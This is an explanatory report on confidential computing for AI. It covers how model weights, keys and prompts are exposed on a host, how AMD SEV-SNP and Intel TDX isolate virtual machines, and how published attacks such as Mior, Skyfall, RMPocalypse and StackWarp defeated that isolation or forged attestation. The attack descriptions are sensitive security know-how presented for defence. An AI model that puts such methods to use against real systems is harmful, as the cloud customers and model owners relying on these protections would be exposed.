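# Confidential computing for AI: protecting decrypted model weights and data from the host machine and on the path to the accelerator

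## Why weights and data are exposed while a model runs

Confidential computing is a family of hardware techniques that keep data secret from whoever operates the computer that processes it. The processor works on the data inside an isolated area that the rest of the machine cannot read. This is useful to banks, hospitals and public agencies when they rent machines from a cloud company, and also to AI developers. The techniques now extend to GPUs, the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic.

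An AI developer most needs to protect the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains that a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights, and computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Users also have secrets to protect in the prompts they send.

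### Where ordinary encryption stops

A developer can encrypt model weights before uploading them, and a user's browser encrypts a prompt before sending it, but the computer normally has to decrypt both to run the model. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, says that cloud systems traditionally encrypt data at rest and in transit but decrypt it for processing. A neural network produces its answer by multiplying numbers derived from the prompt by the weights, layer after layer. The multiplier circuits need the decrypted values because multiplying ordinary ciphertext doesn't produce a useful result.

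Homomorphic encryption is the exception because it lets a server compute on encrypted data. Some operation on the encrypted forms of *a* and *b* yields a result that decrypts to *a × b*, so a server could run a whole model without seeing any unencrypted numbers. But a 70-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights performs roughly 70 billion multiplications for every token it writes, so a large overhead on each one makes the service impractical. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security firm Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats full decryption as a requirement because homomorphic methods had not matured to the scale and speed required for inference. Homomorphic encryption by itself also gives no assurance that the server ran the right computation.

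### Three parties with different secrets

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to an AI computation. The model owner, usually the company that trained the model, wants to hide the weights and architecture from the other two. The data owner, who sends the prompts, wants to hide them and the answers. The service provider supplies the machines and wants to be able to show the others that it cannot read what they put there.

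One company may fill two of these roles, and a system may protect only the weights or only the data. For example, if the provider decrypts incoming prompts and forwards them to a protected model, it can read the prompts but not the weights. The data owner has a harder problem than the model owner because the model owner's software could copy a prompt to a log even if the prompt is hidden from the provider. The data owner therefore needs a way to check what that software does.

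### Who can read what on an ordinary server

A rented AI server runs several layers of software, and each layer can normally read everything in the layers above it. The top layer is the application, which loads the model and answers requests. Its memory holds the weights and the prompts of every user it is serving.

The application runs on a guest operating system inside a virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others. The core of the guest system and anyone who logs in as administrator can read the memory of any program in that virtual machine. The guest also contains the drivers, the programs that control devices such as GPUs.

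The guest runs on top of the hypervisor, the host software that creates virtual machines and divides the processor and memory among them. (Throughout, the host means the physical server, the software that runs it and the people who administer it.) Reshetova and Bilbao state in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation, that the host traditionally has unlimited access to guest data. A hypervisor can pause a guest, copy its whole memory to a file and resume the guest. Ordinary virtualisation protects customers from each other and the host from its customers, but it doesn't protect customers from the host.

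Firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine, loads before the hypervisor. On common server processors, part of it keeps running afterwards in a mode that can read the memory of the hypervisor and every guest. Most servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own network connection. Administrators use it to restart the machine remotely, watch its console or replace its firmware, and on some boards it can also read main memory.

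GPUs, network cards and storage drives read and write memory without the processor's help, which is called direct memory access (DMA). They do this over PCIe, the standard bus that connects them to the processor. Servers have a unit that restricts each device to certain memory addresses, but the hypervisor sets the restrictions.

Finally, someone with physical access to the machine can read its memory without a password. They can plug in a device that uses DMA, watch the signals between the processor and its memory, or chill the memory modules so they keep their contents long enough to be read elsewhere.

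The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) argues that security in any layer is only as strong as the layers beneath it. A guest system therefore cannot defend itself against the hypervisor beneath it by running better software.

### Following 140 GB through the machine

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters stored at 2 bytes each, for a total of 140 GB. Its owner has encrypted the file with a 32-byte key and keeps the key on another machine, in a key management service (KMS), which stores keys and releases them under set rules.

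The file arrives in processor memory from storage, still encrypted. To get the key from the KMS, the application presents an access credential, typically a token or password that it holds in memory and may have read from a configuration file. The KMS returns the key over an encrypted connection, but the key is then held unencrypted in processor memory. The application uses it to decrypt the weights. It may decrypt the file in pieces, so that all 140 GB are never in memory at once, but every byte is there unencrypted at some point.

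The driver next places the weights in staging memory, a region of processor memory that the GPU can read by DMA, and the GPU copies them across the PCIe bus. On an ordinary machine, they cross unencrypted. A current 16-lane link moves about 63 GB per second in each direction, so the whole model could cross in a little over two seconds. If each GPU has only 80 GB of memory, as many do, the owner must split the model across at least two, and the GPUs exchange intermediate results while the model runs. The weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the service runs, which may be weeks.

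A prompt takes a similar route to the weights but passes through an additional server first. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* identifies two places where the company's service must handle unencrypted prompts: the API server, which receives the request and converts the text into tokens, and the inference server, which runs the model. Tokens are just numbers that represent pieces of words, so converting a prompt into tokens doesn't conceal it. From the inference server's memory, the tokens take the same path as the weights, through staging memory and over the bus, and the answer returns the same way.

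| Place | Weights | Decryption key | Access credential | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | encrypted | absent | plain, if in a configuration file | plain, if the service logs it |
| Network | encrypted | encrypted | encrypted | encrypted |
| Processor memory | **plain** | **plain** | **plain** | **plain** |
| Staging memory | **plain** | absent | absent | **plain** |
| PCIe bus to the GPU | **plain** | absent | absent | **plain** |
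| GPU memory | **plain** | absent | absent | **plain** |

Processor memory is the worst place on this route because it also holds the two smallest items, and smaller items are easier to steal. One defence that RAND discusses is to cap the rate at which data can leave a server that holds weights, for example at 400 KB per hour. RAND advises assuming that a thief would settle for a compressed copy at 4 bits per weight, which is 35 GB for this model. At 400 KB per hour, that copy would take about ten years to leave, while the 32-byte key would take under a third of a second. Owners often protect the encrypted file less strongly than the running model because they assume nobody can read it, but a thief who has the key can decrypt it.

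Stolen credentials may also give an attacker access to other data stores and machines. RAND cites the NotPetya attack, in which malware extracted passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to access others.

### What confidential computing promises

The Confidential Computing Consortium defines confidential computing as protecting data in use "by performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area where outsiders cannot read the data or alter the data or code. Outsiders include the host operating system, the hypervisor, the administrators and the owner of the infrastructure. Hardware enforces this boundary, and current server processors do so largely by encrypting memory. "Attested" means that the hardware can sign a statement of what is running, which a remote party checks before sending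 any secrets. The consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) holds that a protected virtual machine does not meet the definition if nobody verifies its state.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who fully controls everything outside the TEE, including the machine it runs on, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. This attacker could be an intruder, a bribed technician or one of the other two parties. The host still starts the virtual machine, schedules it and carries all its traffic, so Reshetova and Bilbao warn that the guest must not trust anything the host supplies, including the time of day and the random numbers used to make keys.

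Confidential computing does not promise to stop every attack. The host controls the processor time and power, so it can always stop the workload. The protection also doesn't cover attacks that open the chip package, for example to scrape away its layers and probe the circuits with an electron microscope. The Confidential Computing Consortium also excludes tampering during the manufacture of the chip that provides the TEE. The customer remains responsible for flaws in the software inside the TEE.

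A TEE also does not stop someone from extracting a model through its normal outputs. An attacker who sends enough questions can train an imitation on the answers, which leave the TEE by design. RAND says this applies even to the most heavily sealed hardware it proposes, and relies on other defences, such as query limits and monitoring, to address it.

Sources disagree about whether confidential computing covers some attacks. In its 2022 analysis, the consortium counts simpler physical attacks as in scope, such as reading chilled memory modules and monitoring the memory bus. In its 2026 paper, it says more cautiously that the technology does not stop all physical attacks and relies partly on the security of the building. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* that the threat model of confidential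 virtual machines omits physical protection and side channels (clues such as timing or power use that reveal what a chip is computing), so customers end up relying on a trusted cloud company after all. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI (2025) values the technology as an added layer of defence but judges it insufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. This is a serious criticism because the threat model includes such administrators.

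### What RAND's top two security levels require

RAND's 2024 report grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5, by the attacker a system should withstand. A system at SL4 should withstand routine operations by leading state-backed groups, each of which can mount more than a hundred a year. A system at SL5 should also withstand the few operations that the most capable states make top priorities.

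Confidential computing enters at SL4, with the qualification "when available". RAND attaches three conditions:

- The TEE must include protection against physical attacks. RAND noted that the GPU versions of the time had none.
- A key generated inside the TEE, and stored only there, must encrypt the weights.
- The TEE may run only signed code that the owner has specified and audited in advance, and that code may output only the model's response.

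The second condition rules out the setup in the 140 GB example, where an outside KMS sends the key to the server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read this condition as effectively requiring a KMS inside the TEE. They describe such a KMS as hard to build on some current designs because a protected virtual machine may have no persistent storage of its own.

SL5 keeps all of this and adds a choice between holding the weights on a completely isolated network and putting them in a device modelled on the hardware security module, the sealed unit that certificate authorities use for their most sensitive keys. The weights themselves, not only the key, would stay within the device's TEE. The device would allow only inference and restricted fine-tuning, with these limits built into the hardware, and would have a tamperproof enclosure. In 2024, RAND knew of no working example and considered SL5 out of reach.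 It also called for four independent layers of security at SL4 and eight at SL5, each meant to hold if all the others fail, so a TEE alone satisfies neither level.

RAND's June 2024 revision added acknowledgments, corrected formatting and extended the appendix on attack methods, but did not change the levels. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) introduces another five-level scale, for research know-how rather than weights. A separate non-profit, the SL5 Task Force, has done the substantial work of developing SL5 and released a preliminary draft standard in March 2026.

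The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary at the accelerator, meaning the GPU or similar chip, and requires it to shut out its own host. Whatever privileges the host has, the accelerator must control access to its own memory, keep its keys out of the host's reach and refuse unsigned code. It must also encrypt its links to other accelerators and resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted, including in the compute cores. The weights would then no longer be exposed in the main processor's memory, because they would stay encrypted until they reached the accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues find that current products fall short, because memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depend on a TEE in the main processor, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

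## How a confidential virtual machine keeps the host out

A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine that runs as a TEE. AMD's EPYC server processors provide this through SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging), and Intel's Xeon processors provide it through TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). In both, the customer runs a mostly ordinary operating system. The hypervisor still starts, pauses and stops the VM but can no longer read its memory.

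*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) traces how each version of AMD's design closed a gap in the one before. The first, SEV, encrypted each VM's memory under its own key but did not protect the registers, the small stores inside a processor that hold the values it is working on. Whenever the VM paused, the processor saved the registers' contents where the hypervisor could read them. SEV-ES encrypted those saved contents too. The hypervisor could still swap, duplicate or restore encrypted pages without reading them, and several research teams showed that this was enough to attack a VM. SEV-SNP, which first appeared in the third-generation EPYC chips (code-named Milan), added a table that records who owns each page of memory.

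### A key for each virtual machine

AMD's keys come from the Secure Processor, a small ARM processor on the same chip as the main cores. It has its own firmware and starts before the main cores. When a confidential VM launches, the Secure Processor generates a random key and loads it into the memory controller, the part of the chip that reads and writes main memory. The key travels over an internal connection that the hypervisor cannot reach.

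Each VM also has a number, which accompanies every memory request it makes. The memory controller uses the number to choose the key, then encrypts data the VM writes to memory and decrypts data it reads back. A processor typically has a few hundred of these numbers. To run more confidential VMs than that, the hypervisor has to deactivate one and flush the caches before it activates another.

The encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes. On Milan chips it has this form:

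C = E_K(P ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

Here P is the original block, C is the encrypted block, E_K is AES encryption with the VM's key, and ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or. T(a) is a value computed from the block's physical address a, so ciphertext copied to another physical address decrypts to nonsense. Later chips use a closely related scheme with a 256-bit key.

The encryption formula contains no random element or counter, so writing the same data twice to the same address gives the same ciphertext. Anyone who can read the ciphertext can see when a value returns to an earlier one, and researchers have used this in practical attacks. *Heracles* (2025) exploits the hypervisor's ability to request that an encrypted page be moved. The processor re-encrypts the page for its new address, again without randomness, which gives the attacker more ciphertexts to compare. To counter such attacks, AMD offers ciphertext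 hiding, an option on current chips that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted data.

Data is unencrypted inside the chip, including in the caches that keep recently used data close to the cores, because decrypting it at every use would be far too slow. The hardware protects it there with access checks alone.

### An attempted read

Suppose the 32-byte key to the 140 GB weights file from the earlier example is in a confidential VM's memory, and an attacker controls the hypervisor. The hypervisor assigned the VM its physical pages, so the attacker knows which ones to search.

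When an attacker uses the hypervisor to read the page that holds the target data, the request reaches the memory controller without the VM's number. The controller therefore doesn't decrypt the data with the VM's key, and the attacker gets only two 16-byte blocks of ciphertext. If ciphertext hiding is on, the attacker doesn't get the ciphertext either. The processor doesn't check the ownership table for hypervisor reads, because encryption already protects the contents.

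On an ordinary machine, the attacker could instead pause the VM while the key is in its registers and read the key from the saved copy. Under SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the saved registers with the VM's memory encryption key before the hypervisor runs again, and it blocks the hypervisor from writing to the area that holds them.

### An attempted remapping

A hypervisor can carry out a remapping attack without reading the guest's memory. A VM's memory addresses are translated twice. The guest's own page tables turn a program's address into a guest physical address, which the guest treats as real. A second set of tables, which the hypervisor controls, turns that into the true location in memory. By editing the second set, the hypervisor can make a guest address lead to a different page. For example, it could lead the guest to an old list of valid credentials that still includes one the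 guest has since revoked.

AMD's defence is the Reverse Map Table. It has a 16-byte entry for each 4 KB page of physical memory, so it uses about 4 GB on a server with 1 TB. Each entry records which VM owns the page, the guest address where it must appear, and whether the guest has accepted it. Only the hypervisor can assign a page, and only the guest can accept one. The hardware clears the acceptance mark whenever the hypervisor changes an assignment.

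Asad and colleagues follow one attack through these rules:

1. Guest address A leads to physical page X. The entry for X names this VM and address A, and the guest has accepted the page and written data to it.
2. The hypervisor assigns another page, Y, to the same VM at the same address. The hardware marks Y as not accepted.
3. The hypervisor edits its page tables so that A leads to Y.
4. The guest reads from A. The processor finds the right owner and the right address in the entry for Y, but no acceptance, and raises an exception instead of returning data.

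The guest has already accepted address A once, so the exception can only mean that the page behind it has changed, and the guest should shut down. The shutdown depends on the guest's software. If the software accepted the address again instead, the hypervisor could switch between X and Y at will.

Two variations fail earlier. The hypervisor can't map a second guest address to page X because the entry for X allows only one address. It can't write an old copy of the ciphertext back into X either, because the processor checks every hypervisor write against the table. *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026) shows the permitted changes in a diagram of page states. The hypervisor, the guest and the Secure Processor's firmware each have their own transitions, and the hardware rejects all others.

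The table guards against tampering that memory encryption does not prevent. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither AMD's nor Intel's memory encryption provides freshness, the assurance that data is the latest version written. Both companies gave it up so that the encryption could handle large cloud workloads. Old ciphertext put back at its original address still decrypts correctly, and only the access rules prevent someone from putting it there. An attacker who can rewrite the table therefore faces no second defence against tampering.

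### Intel's protected page tables

Intel gives control of the second set of page tables for a VM's private memory to the TDX module, Intel-signed software that runs in a processor mode the hypervisor cannot enter. Only the module can edit these tables, and it keeps them encrypted under that VM's key. The hypervisor must call the module to add or remove a page, and the guest must accept a new page before using it. This would stop the attack in the remapping example at the third step. However, the design requires trusting a sizeable piece of software, whose base specification (Intel, 2026) is 221 pages long.

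| Action by a hostile host | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Read a private page | gets ciphertext, or nothing with ciphertext hiding | gets a fixed value |
| Write to a private page | the processor blocks the write | the write succeeds, but the guest's next read of the page triggers an error |
| Swap the page behind an address | the guest gets an exception | the hypervisor cannot edit the table |
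| Read saved registers | gets ciphertext | the module saves them in encrypted memory and clears them first |

TDX has two integrity modes. In the default mode, the hardware marks memory as private or not private, which is enough to detect a stray write by the host. The stronger mode adds a cryptographic check, so data written under one VM's key fails the check when another VM reads it. De Meulemeester and colleagues bypassed both modes with an interposer, a small circuit in the memory socket. This attack needs physical access, and the next section covers it along with the forging of attestation reports.

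### What the hypervisor still controls

The hypervisor schedules a confidential VM, carries its traffic, sets how much memory it gets and delivers its interrupts. It can also track when the VM pauses, how long each operation takes and which pages the VM accesses.

AMD does not promise to protect most of what an attacker can learn from these observations. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* responds to researchers who spied on confidential VMs through features that monitor and divide up the cache and memory bandwidth, and calls all their techniques out of scope. AMD's *SNPeek* likewise classes the methods of an open-source toolkit, which traces SEV-SNP machines and estimates leakage with machine learning, as already known. This exclusion is large because the hypervisor is better placed than anyone else to observe a VM. Software that handles keys therefore has to protect them itself,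 for example by taking the same time whatever the key is.

The guest still needs the hypervisor's help. When a program checks which features the processor has, an ordinary hypervisor reads the request from the guest's registers and fills in the answer. Under SEV-SNP, the processor instead raises an exception inside the guest. The guest's handler copies only the necessary values to a page shared with the hypervisor and requests the operation. The handler then compares the answer with a list in the VM's launch image. Some answers have no such list, so the guest must treat them as untrusted.

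Interrupts also need to be restricted, because a badly timed one can make the guest's kernel misbehave. In an optional mode, the hypervisor can only signal that an event has occurred, and the guest's own software determines the response. The newest chips let the guest list the interrupts it will accept. Neither measure prevents the hypervisor from delaying a signal.

SEV-SNP can also divide a VM into four privilege levels. A small security module at the top level can store secrets that even a compromised guest kernel cannot read. Without such a module, an attacker who breaks into the kernel can access everything in the VM.

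AMD does not promise that SEV-SNP will stop physical attacks. As Asad and colleagues note, customers must therefore still trust the cloud company with physical control of the machine, even though they don't have to trust the hypervisor it runs.

### Why devices work through shared memory

A network card or GPU that uses DMA is not part of any VM, so its requests carry no VM number and the memory controller cannot choose a key for them. A hostile hypervisor might still instruct a device to overwrite a private page. The unit that restricts devices to certain addresses therefore also checks the Reverse Map Table and blocks DMA to any private page.

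All input and output therefore pass through pages the guest has marked as shared. The guest sets this mark in its own page tables, and the hypervisor cannot override it. To save a file, the guest copies the data from private memory into a shared page, where the disk controller reads it. Incoming data takes the reverse route. Linux makes these copies automatically but does not encrypt them. The customer has to turn on disk encryption and use encrypted network connections, or the host can read everything that passes through.

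In the 140 GB example, the encrypted file arrives through shared pages, and the guest copies every byte into private memory before decrypting it. Sending the data to the GPU requires another set of shared pages, called staging buffers, which a later section covers. Recent AMD chips can avoid this copying with Trusted I/O, which lets a device access private memory directly after proving its identity to the guest. The server, the device and the guest must all support Trusted I/O.

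### Mior: a graphics card in place of main memory

In November 2026, a team at ETH Zurich published *Mior*, a software-only attack that completely defeats SEV-SNP's isolation by attacking the Reverse Map Table while the Secure Processor is setting it up.

The table is in ordinary memory. The Secure Processor fills it in by sending writes over the Infinity Fabric, the network inside an AMD chip that connects the cores, the Secure Processor, memory and devices. Routing settings determine whether an address leads to memory or to a device. The team changed these settings so that the Secure Processor's writes went to a graphics card the team controlled.

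According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers chose a graphics card because they believe the Secure Processor reads back the values it writes to check them, and a card with its own memory can return those values. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table stayed uninitialized, including the entry that protects the table itself.

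The hypervisor could then rewrite the table's protections. AMD's Secure Processor has debugging commands that read and write a VM's memory unencrypted, normally only if the VM's owner allowed debugging at launch. The team enabled debugging on a VM whose owner had forbidden it, then used the commands to read and change its memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts across two test runs. Ciphertext hiding didn't prevent this because the Secure Processor decrypted the memory itself. In another test, the team made a malicious VM's attestation reports describe a harmless VM.

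To use Mior, an attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS (the server's start-up firmware), plus a PCIe device such as a graphics card. For the tests, the team modified the BIOS to leave the routing settings unlocked. Under AMD's threat model, a hostile host has all of this control, and a server for AI will usually already contain a suitable card. However, an intruder who breaks into a running hypervisor cannot use Mior without also changing the BIOS and restarting SEV-SNP.

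The team tested one processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's current Zen 5 generation. It thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may also be affected, but could not test them because it had no machine from those generations whose BIOS it could change. AMD lists corrected SEV firmware dated August 12, 2026. It planned to give server makers a full platform update in December and to fix embedded chips later. Customers get the BIOS update from the server maker, so in a cloud the host has to install it.

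### Skyfall: secrets left in the cache

Skyfall, published the same week by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, needs only control of the hypervisor. It gets unencrypted data from the cache without altering the Reverse Map Table.

A processor's first-level cache can keep an item in any of several slots. To save time, AMD's chips predict the slot from a short hash of the address and check the full address afterwards. Different addresses can have the same hash, so a program sometimes briefly works with data from the wrong slot. The processor then discards the result, but the data has already affected the timing of other instructions, which an attacker can measure. AMD disclosed the first attacks of this kind, called Transient Scheduler Attacks, in July 2025. *SKYFALL* then showed that the chip also computes these hashes for physical and internal addresses, so an attacker can choose an ordinary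 address that collides with the location of protected data.

In the attack on a confidential VM, the hypervisor deliberately tries to resume the VM in a way that cannot succeed. Before the attempt fails, the processor loads part of the VM's saved registers into the cache, and it skips the usual clean-up. The hypervisor then uses the timing effect to recover the data left in the cache.

The researchers recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test VM. To get the key, they changed the VM's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers, which a real attacker could not do. They say an attacker could instead use SEV-Step, a known technique for advancing a confidential VM one instruction at a time. This is plausible, but their key-recovery test skipped the harder part of the attack, which is stopping an unmodified VM at the right moment.

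Skyfall steals memory much more slowly than Mior, but a disk-encryption key is small enough to fit in a few registers, and with it the host can decrypt its own copy of the disk. The same technique also revealed decrypted microcode (the updatable instructions inside a processor) and memory belonging to the most privileged firmware mode. AMD dates its microcode fix August 12, 2026, and scheduled the platform firmware for November.

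AMD originally said that Zen 5 chips were not vulnerable to two of the Transient Scheduler Attacks, but it reversed this in November and added a third variant, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). By then, Google had protected its hosts and blocked attacks between VMs. To stop leaks between programs inside one VM, customers had to install an operating-system patch and fully stop and restart the VM, but some Linux distributions had not yet released the patch. Google's G4 machines, which carry NVIDIA GPUs, were among those affected.

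### Earlier attacks on AMD's design

Mior was the latest in a series of attacks that included *RMPocalypse*, published in October 2025 by some of the same researchers. *RMPocalypse* exploits a circular problem in the Reverse Map Table: the table's own entries protect it, so it has no protection until they are filled in. AMD meant to let only the Secure Processor write to the table during this interval, but a gap in the barrier let the main cores change 8 bytes. Changing those bytes was enough to compromise the whole table, and the researchers then read and altered encrypted memory, enabled debugging and forged attestation.

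SecurityWeek reports a severity score of 6.0 out of 10 for the flaw, which seems low for a complete break. The standard scoring system lowers the score if the attacker needs high privileges to begin with. This is misleading for confidential computing, which exists to stop highly privileged attackers.

Fabricked followed in April 2026 and was the first attack on SEV-SNP through the Infinity Fabric. The BIOS is supposed to make two calls that lock the routing settings, but Tom's Hardware explains that a malicious BIOS can leave them out. The team also found that the fabric applied its device rules to the Secure Processor's requests before its memory rules. By combining the two flaws, they diverted the writes that should have set up the table, which left it full of zeros. AMD released a fix. The Mior team says its own attack, which worked on firmware from before and after that fix, uses a separate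 flaw.

BreakFAST (2026) corrupts the Secure Processor's exchanges with memory to make it act for the attacker. Staleus (2026) makes the Secure Processor and the main cores read different versions of the same memory. The hypervisor can then forge the records that describe a confidential VM and gain full read and write access to a VM that has passed attestation. The researchers reported Staleus to AMD in September 2025.

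StackWarp, published in January 2026, targets a different part of the chip. Programs keep temporary data and return addresses in an area of memory called the stack, and AMD's cores have a circuit that tracks the current position in it. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, found that a hypervisor can shift this position by up to 640 bytes in a single manipulation on every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5. The program then reads the wrong data or returns to the wrong address.

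The attacker never sees decrypted memory, but the resulting errors can reveal secrets or let the attacker bypass checks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the team recovered a 2048-bit RSA private key from one faulty signature, logged in without a password, and ran their own code in the guest's kernel. AMD released microcode updates in July and October 2025, before publication, and scheduled updates for some embedded chips for April 2026.

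### Attacks on Intel TDX

Most published software attacks on TDX observe a VM or target the software around it. TDXdown (2024), an early example from the University of Lübeck, concerns single-stepping, in which a hypervisor interrupts a VM after every instruction and can follow a program's path closely enough to infer secrets from it. Skyfall would need this technique in practice. Wilke (2025), a later thesis from the same university, examines how well the AMD and Intel designs deliver the security they promise.

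Intel built a defence against single-stepping into the TDX module. If a VM runs for a suspiciously short time before an interrupt, the module runs a random number of further instructions before it returns control to the host. TDXdown got around this by slowing the processor's clock, so that even one instruction took long enough to look normal. It also showed that the defence leaked how many instructions the VM had executed, which can reveal information about a key if a program takes more steps for some keys than for others. Intel updated the module to block the clock attack. TDXploit (2025) then got past the defence again with new stepping techniques and combined them with attacks on the cache.

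The most serious recent flaws are in the software that moves a running VM to another server. A VM's memory key never leaves the processor, so a small helper VM on each machine, called the Migration Trust Domain, checks the other machine and agrees on a key for the transfer. An attacker who can impersonate the destination could receive the VM's contents. Kovacs's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 flaws in November, including critical ones in TDX software. OffSeq's summary of that story, *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026), places three critical flaws in the migration software, including one that could let an attacker run code remotely. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-44685* (2026) describes another that lets an attacker bypass authentication with a false identity, and rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Intel has released patches. A VM whose owner forbids migration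 does not depend on the helper VM.

### Separate errors or a weak design?

These are arguably ordinary mistakes. The attacks have different causes, and AMD and Intel have released or scheduled fixes for many of them. Neither the encryption nor the rules of the Reverse Map Table turned out to be wrong. The known attacks come from researchers who reported them in advance, and neither AMD nor Google has reported real-world use of the Transient Scheduler flaws.

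RMPocalypse, Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior all attack AMD's start-up process by exploiting the same dependency. The Secure Processor keeps its most important records in ordinary memory and reaches them through a path that an untrusted BIOS helps configure. The researchers group Fabricked and its successors into one class of attack, which they call XCA. The BreakFAST paper proposes changes to the architecture as well as stopgap fixes for the individual flaws.

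AMD has no obvious way to remove the dependency. The table is too large to keep inside the chip. Reading values back after writing them does not help if a graphics card can return the expected values, so the Secure Processor would have to verify the route itself. Until it does, more attacks of this kind seem likely. Each may also defeat the protection completely, because the memory encryption cannot detect that the table is wrong.

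Skyfall and StackWarp both exploit the kinds of time-saving circuits that all fast processors have, in cores that the host and guest take turns using. Microcode can correct each flaw, but Skyfall relied partly on gaps in the previous year's fixes. TDX runs on cores with the same kinds of circuits. Fewer complete breaks of TDX are known, which is some evidence in its favour, but not much, because the count also depends on how many researchers have looked and where.

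Even when a patch removes a flaw completely, customers stay exposed for a while. AMD's corrected firmware for Mior is dated August, but the update for server makers was not due until December, and OffSeq reports that some of AMD's other fixes will take until 2027. The host also decides when to install fixes. A customer who distrusts the host therefore needs to refuse machines with outdated firmware, which is possible only if the machine can prove which version it runs. That proof has already failed on Milan chips, because Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret behind AMD's signatures, which allows a host to claim any version.

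## How a machine proves its state, and how the proof has been forged

A customer who distrusts the host needs evidence about the machine that the host cannot forge. Attestation provides this evidence in a report signed with a key that only the chip should be able to use. A program called the verifier, which the customer runs or trusts, checks the report before the customer sends a decryption key or a prompt. An attacker who can forge the report doesn't need to break the memory protection, because the customer will send the secrets to a machine without that protection.

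### From a fused secret to a signed report

Each AMD server processor has a root seed, a 32-byte secret stored in fuses on the chip. Shen and Qin reverse-engineered how the chip turns this seed into a signing key. At start-up, permanent code in the Secure Processor reads the seed, derives a value from it for the next stage, and then blocks all reads of those fuses until the machine loses power.

The derived value depends on the firmware version. Each updatable layer has a security version number v between 0 and 255, and the chip computes

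s_v = H^(255−v)(s_255)

Here s_255 is the root seed, and H^n means applying a one-way hash function n times. Firmware at version 10 therefore receives the root seed hashed 245 times. It can hash that value once more to get the value for version 9, but it can't undo a hash to get the value for version 11. The chip repeats the calculation for each of three layers: the Secure Processor's bootloader, its SEV firmware and the main cores' microcode. The final value yields the signing key.

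AMD designed this chain to stop rollback attacks. In the older SEV, a chip had one fixed signing key for all firmware versions. A host could load old firmware with a known flaw, steal the key and use it to claim to be running the newest version. With the chain, a key stolen from old firmware can sign only for that version or earlier ones.

When a confidential VM launches, the Secure Processor computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the VM's initial memory. Changing one byte of the image gives a completely different hash. The rest of the process goes as follows:

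1. The verifier sends the guest a random number that it has never used before.
2. The guest passes this number to the Secure Processor, often with a hash of a public key it has just created.
3. The Secure Processor puts both into a report, adds the measurement, the VM's settings and the firmware versions, and signs it.
4. The verifier obtains AMD's certificate for that chip and firmware version, follows the signatures up to AMD's root key, and checks that AMD has not revoked any certificate on the way.
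5. The verifier compares the measurement and versions with the values it expects.

The fresh random number stops the host from presenting an old report made when the machine was in a good state. The final comparison matters just as much, because a genuine chip will sign an accurate report about a malicious VM. The customer has to know the correct hash in advance, and usually computes it from the VM image.

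Intel's report is similar, but the TDX module describes the VM and a small protected program called the Quoting Enclave signs the description. An enclave is a TEE that covers part of a program rather than a whole VM, and Intel builds it with an older technology, SGX (Software Guard Extensions). Another enclave holds a key that Intel has certified for that processor and uses it to sign the Quoting Enclave's key. The verifier checks the versions in the report against Intel's published list, and the best result is "UpToDate". Unlike AMD's Secure Processor, the enclaves run on the main cores and keep their working data in ordinary memory modules, protected by memory encryption.

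### The GPU's report

NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing mode (GPU-CC), introduced with the Hopper generation, extends a confidential VM's protection to the GPU. The GPU has its own attestation process, which Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed on an H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting the messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip.

The GPU's proof starts with a device identity key, unique to that GPU, which NVIDIA puts in its fuses during manufacture. At start-up, the GPU derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of the firmware it has loaded, so different firmware produces a different key. The device identity key then signs a certificate for the attestation key.

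The verifier, which here runs inside the confidential VM, collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and its device identity. The NVIDIA driver supplies those for the authority that provisioned the GPU, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root. A compromised driver could supply a false root, so the verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy. It also checks with an NVIDIA online service whether each certificate has been revoked. This lets NVIDIA revoke the certificate of a GPU whose key has leaked, but only if NVIDIA learns of the leak.

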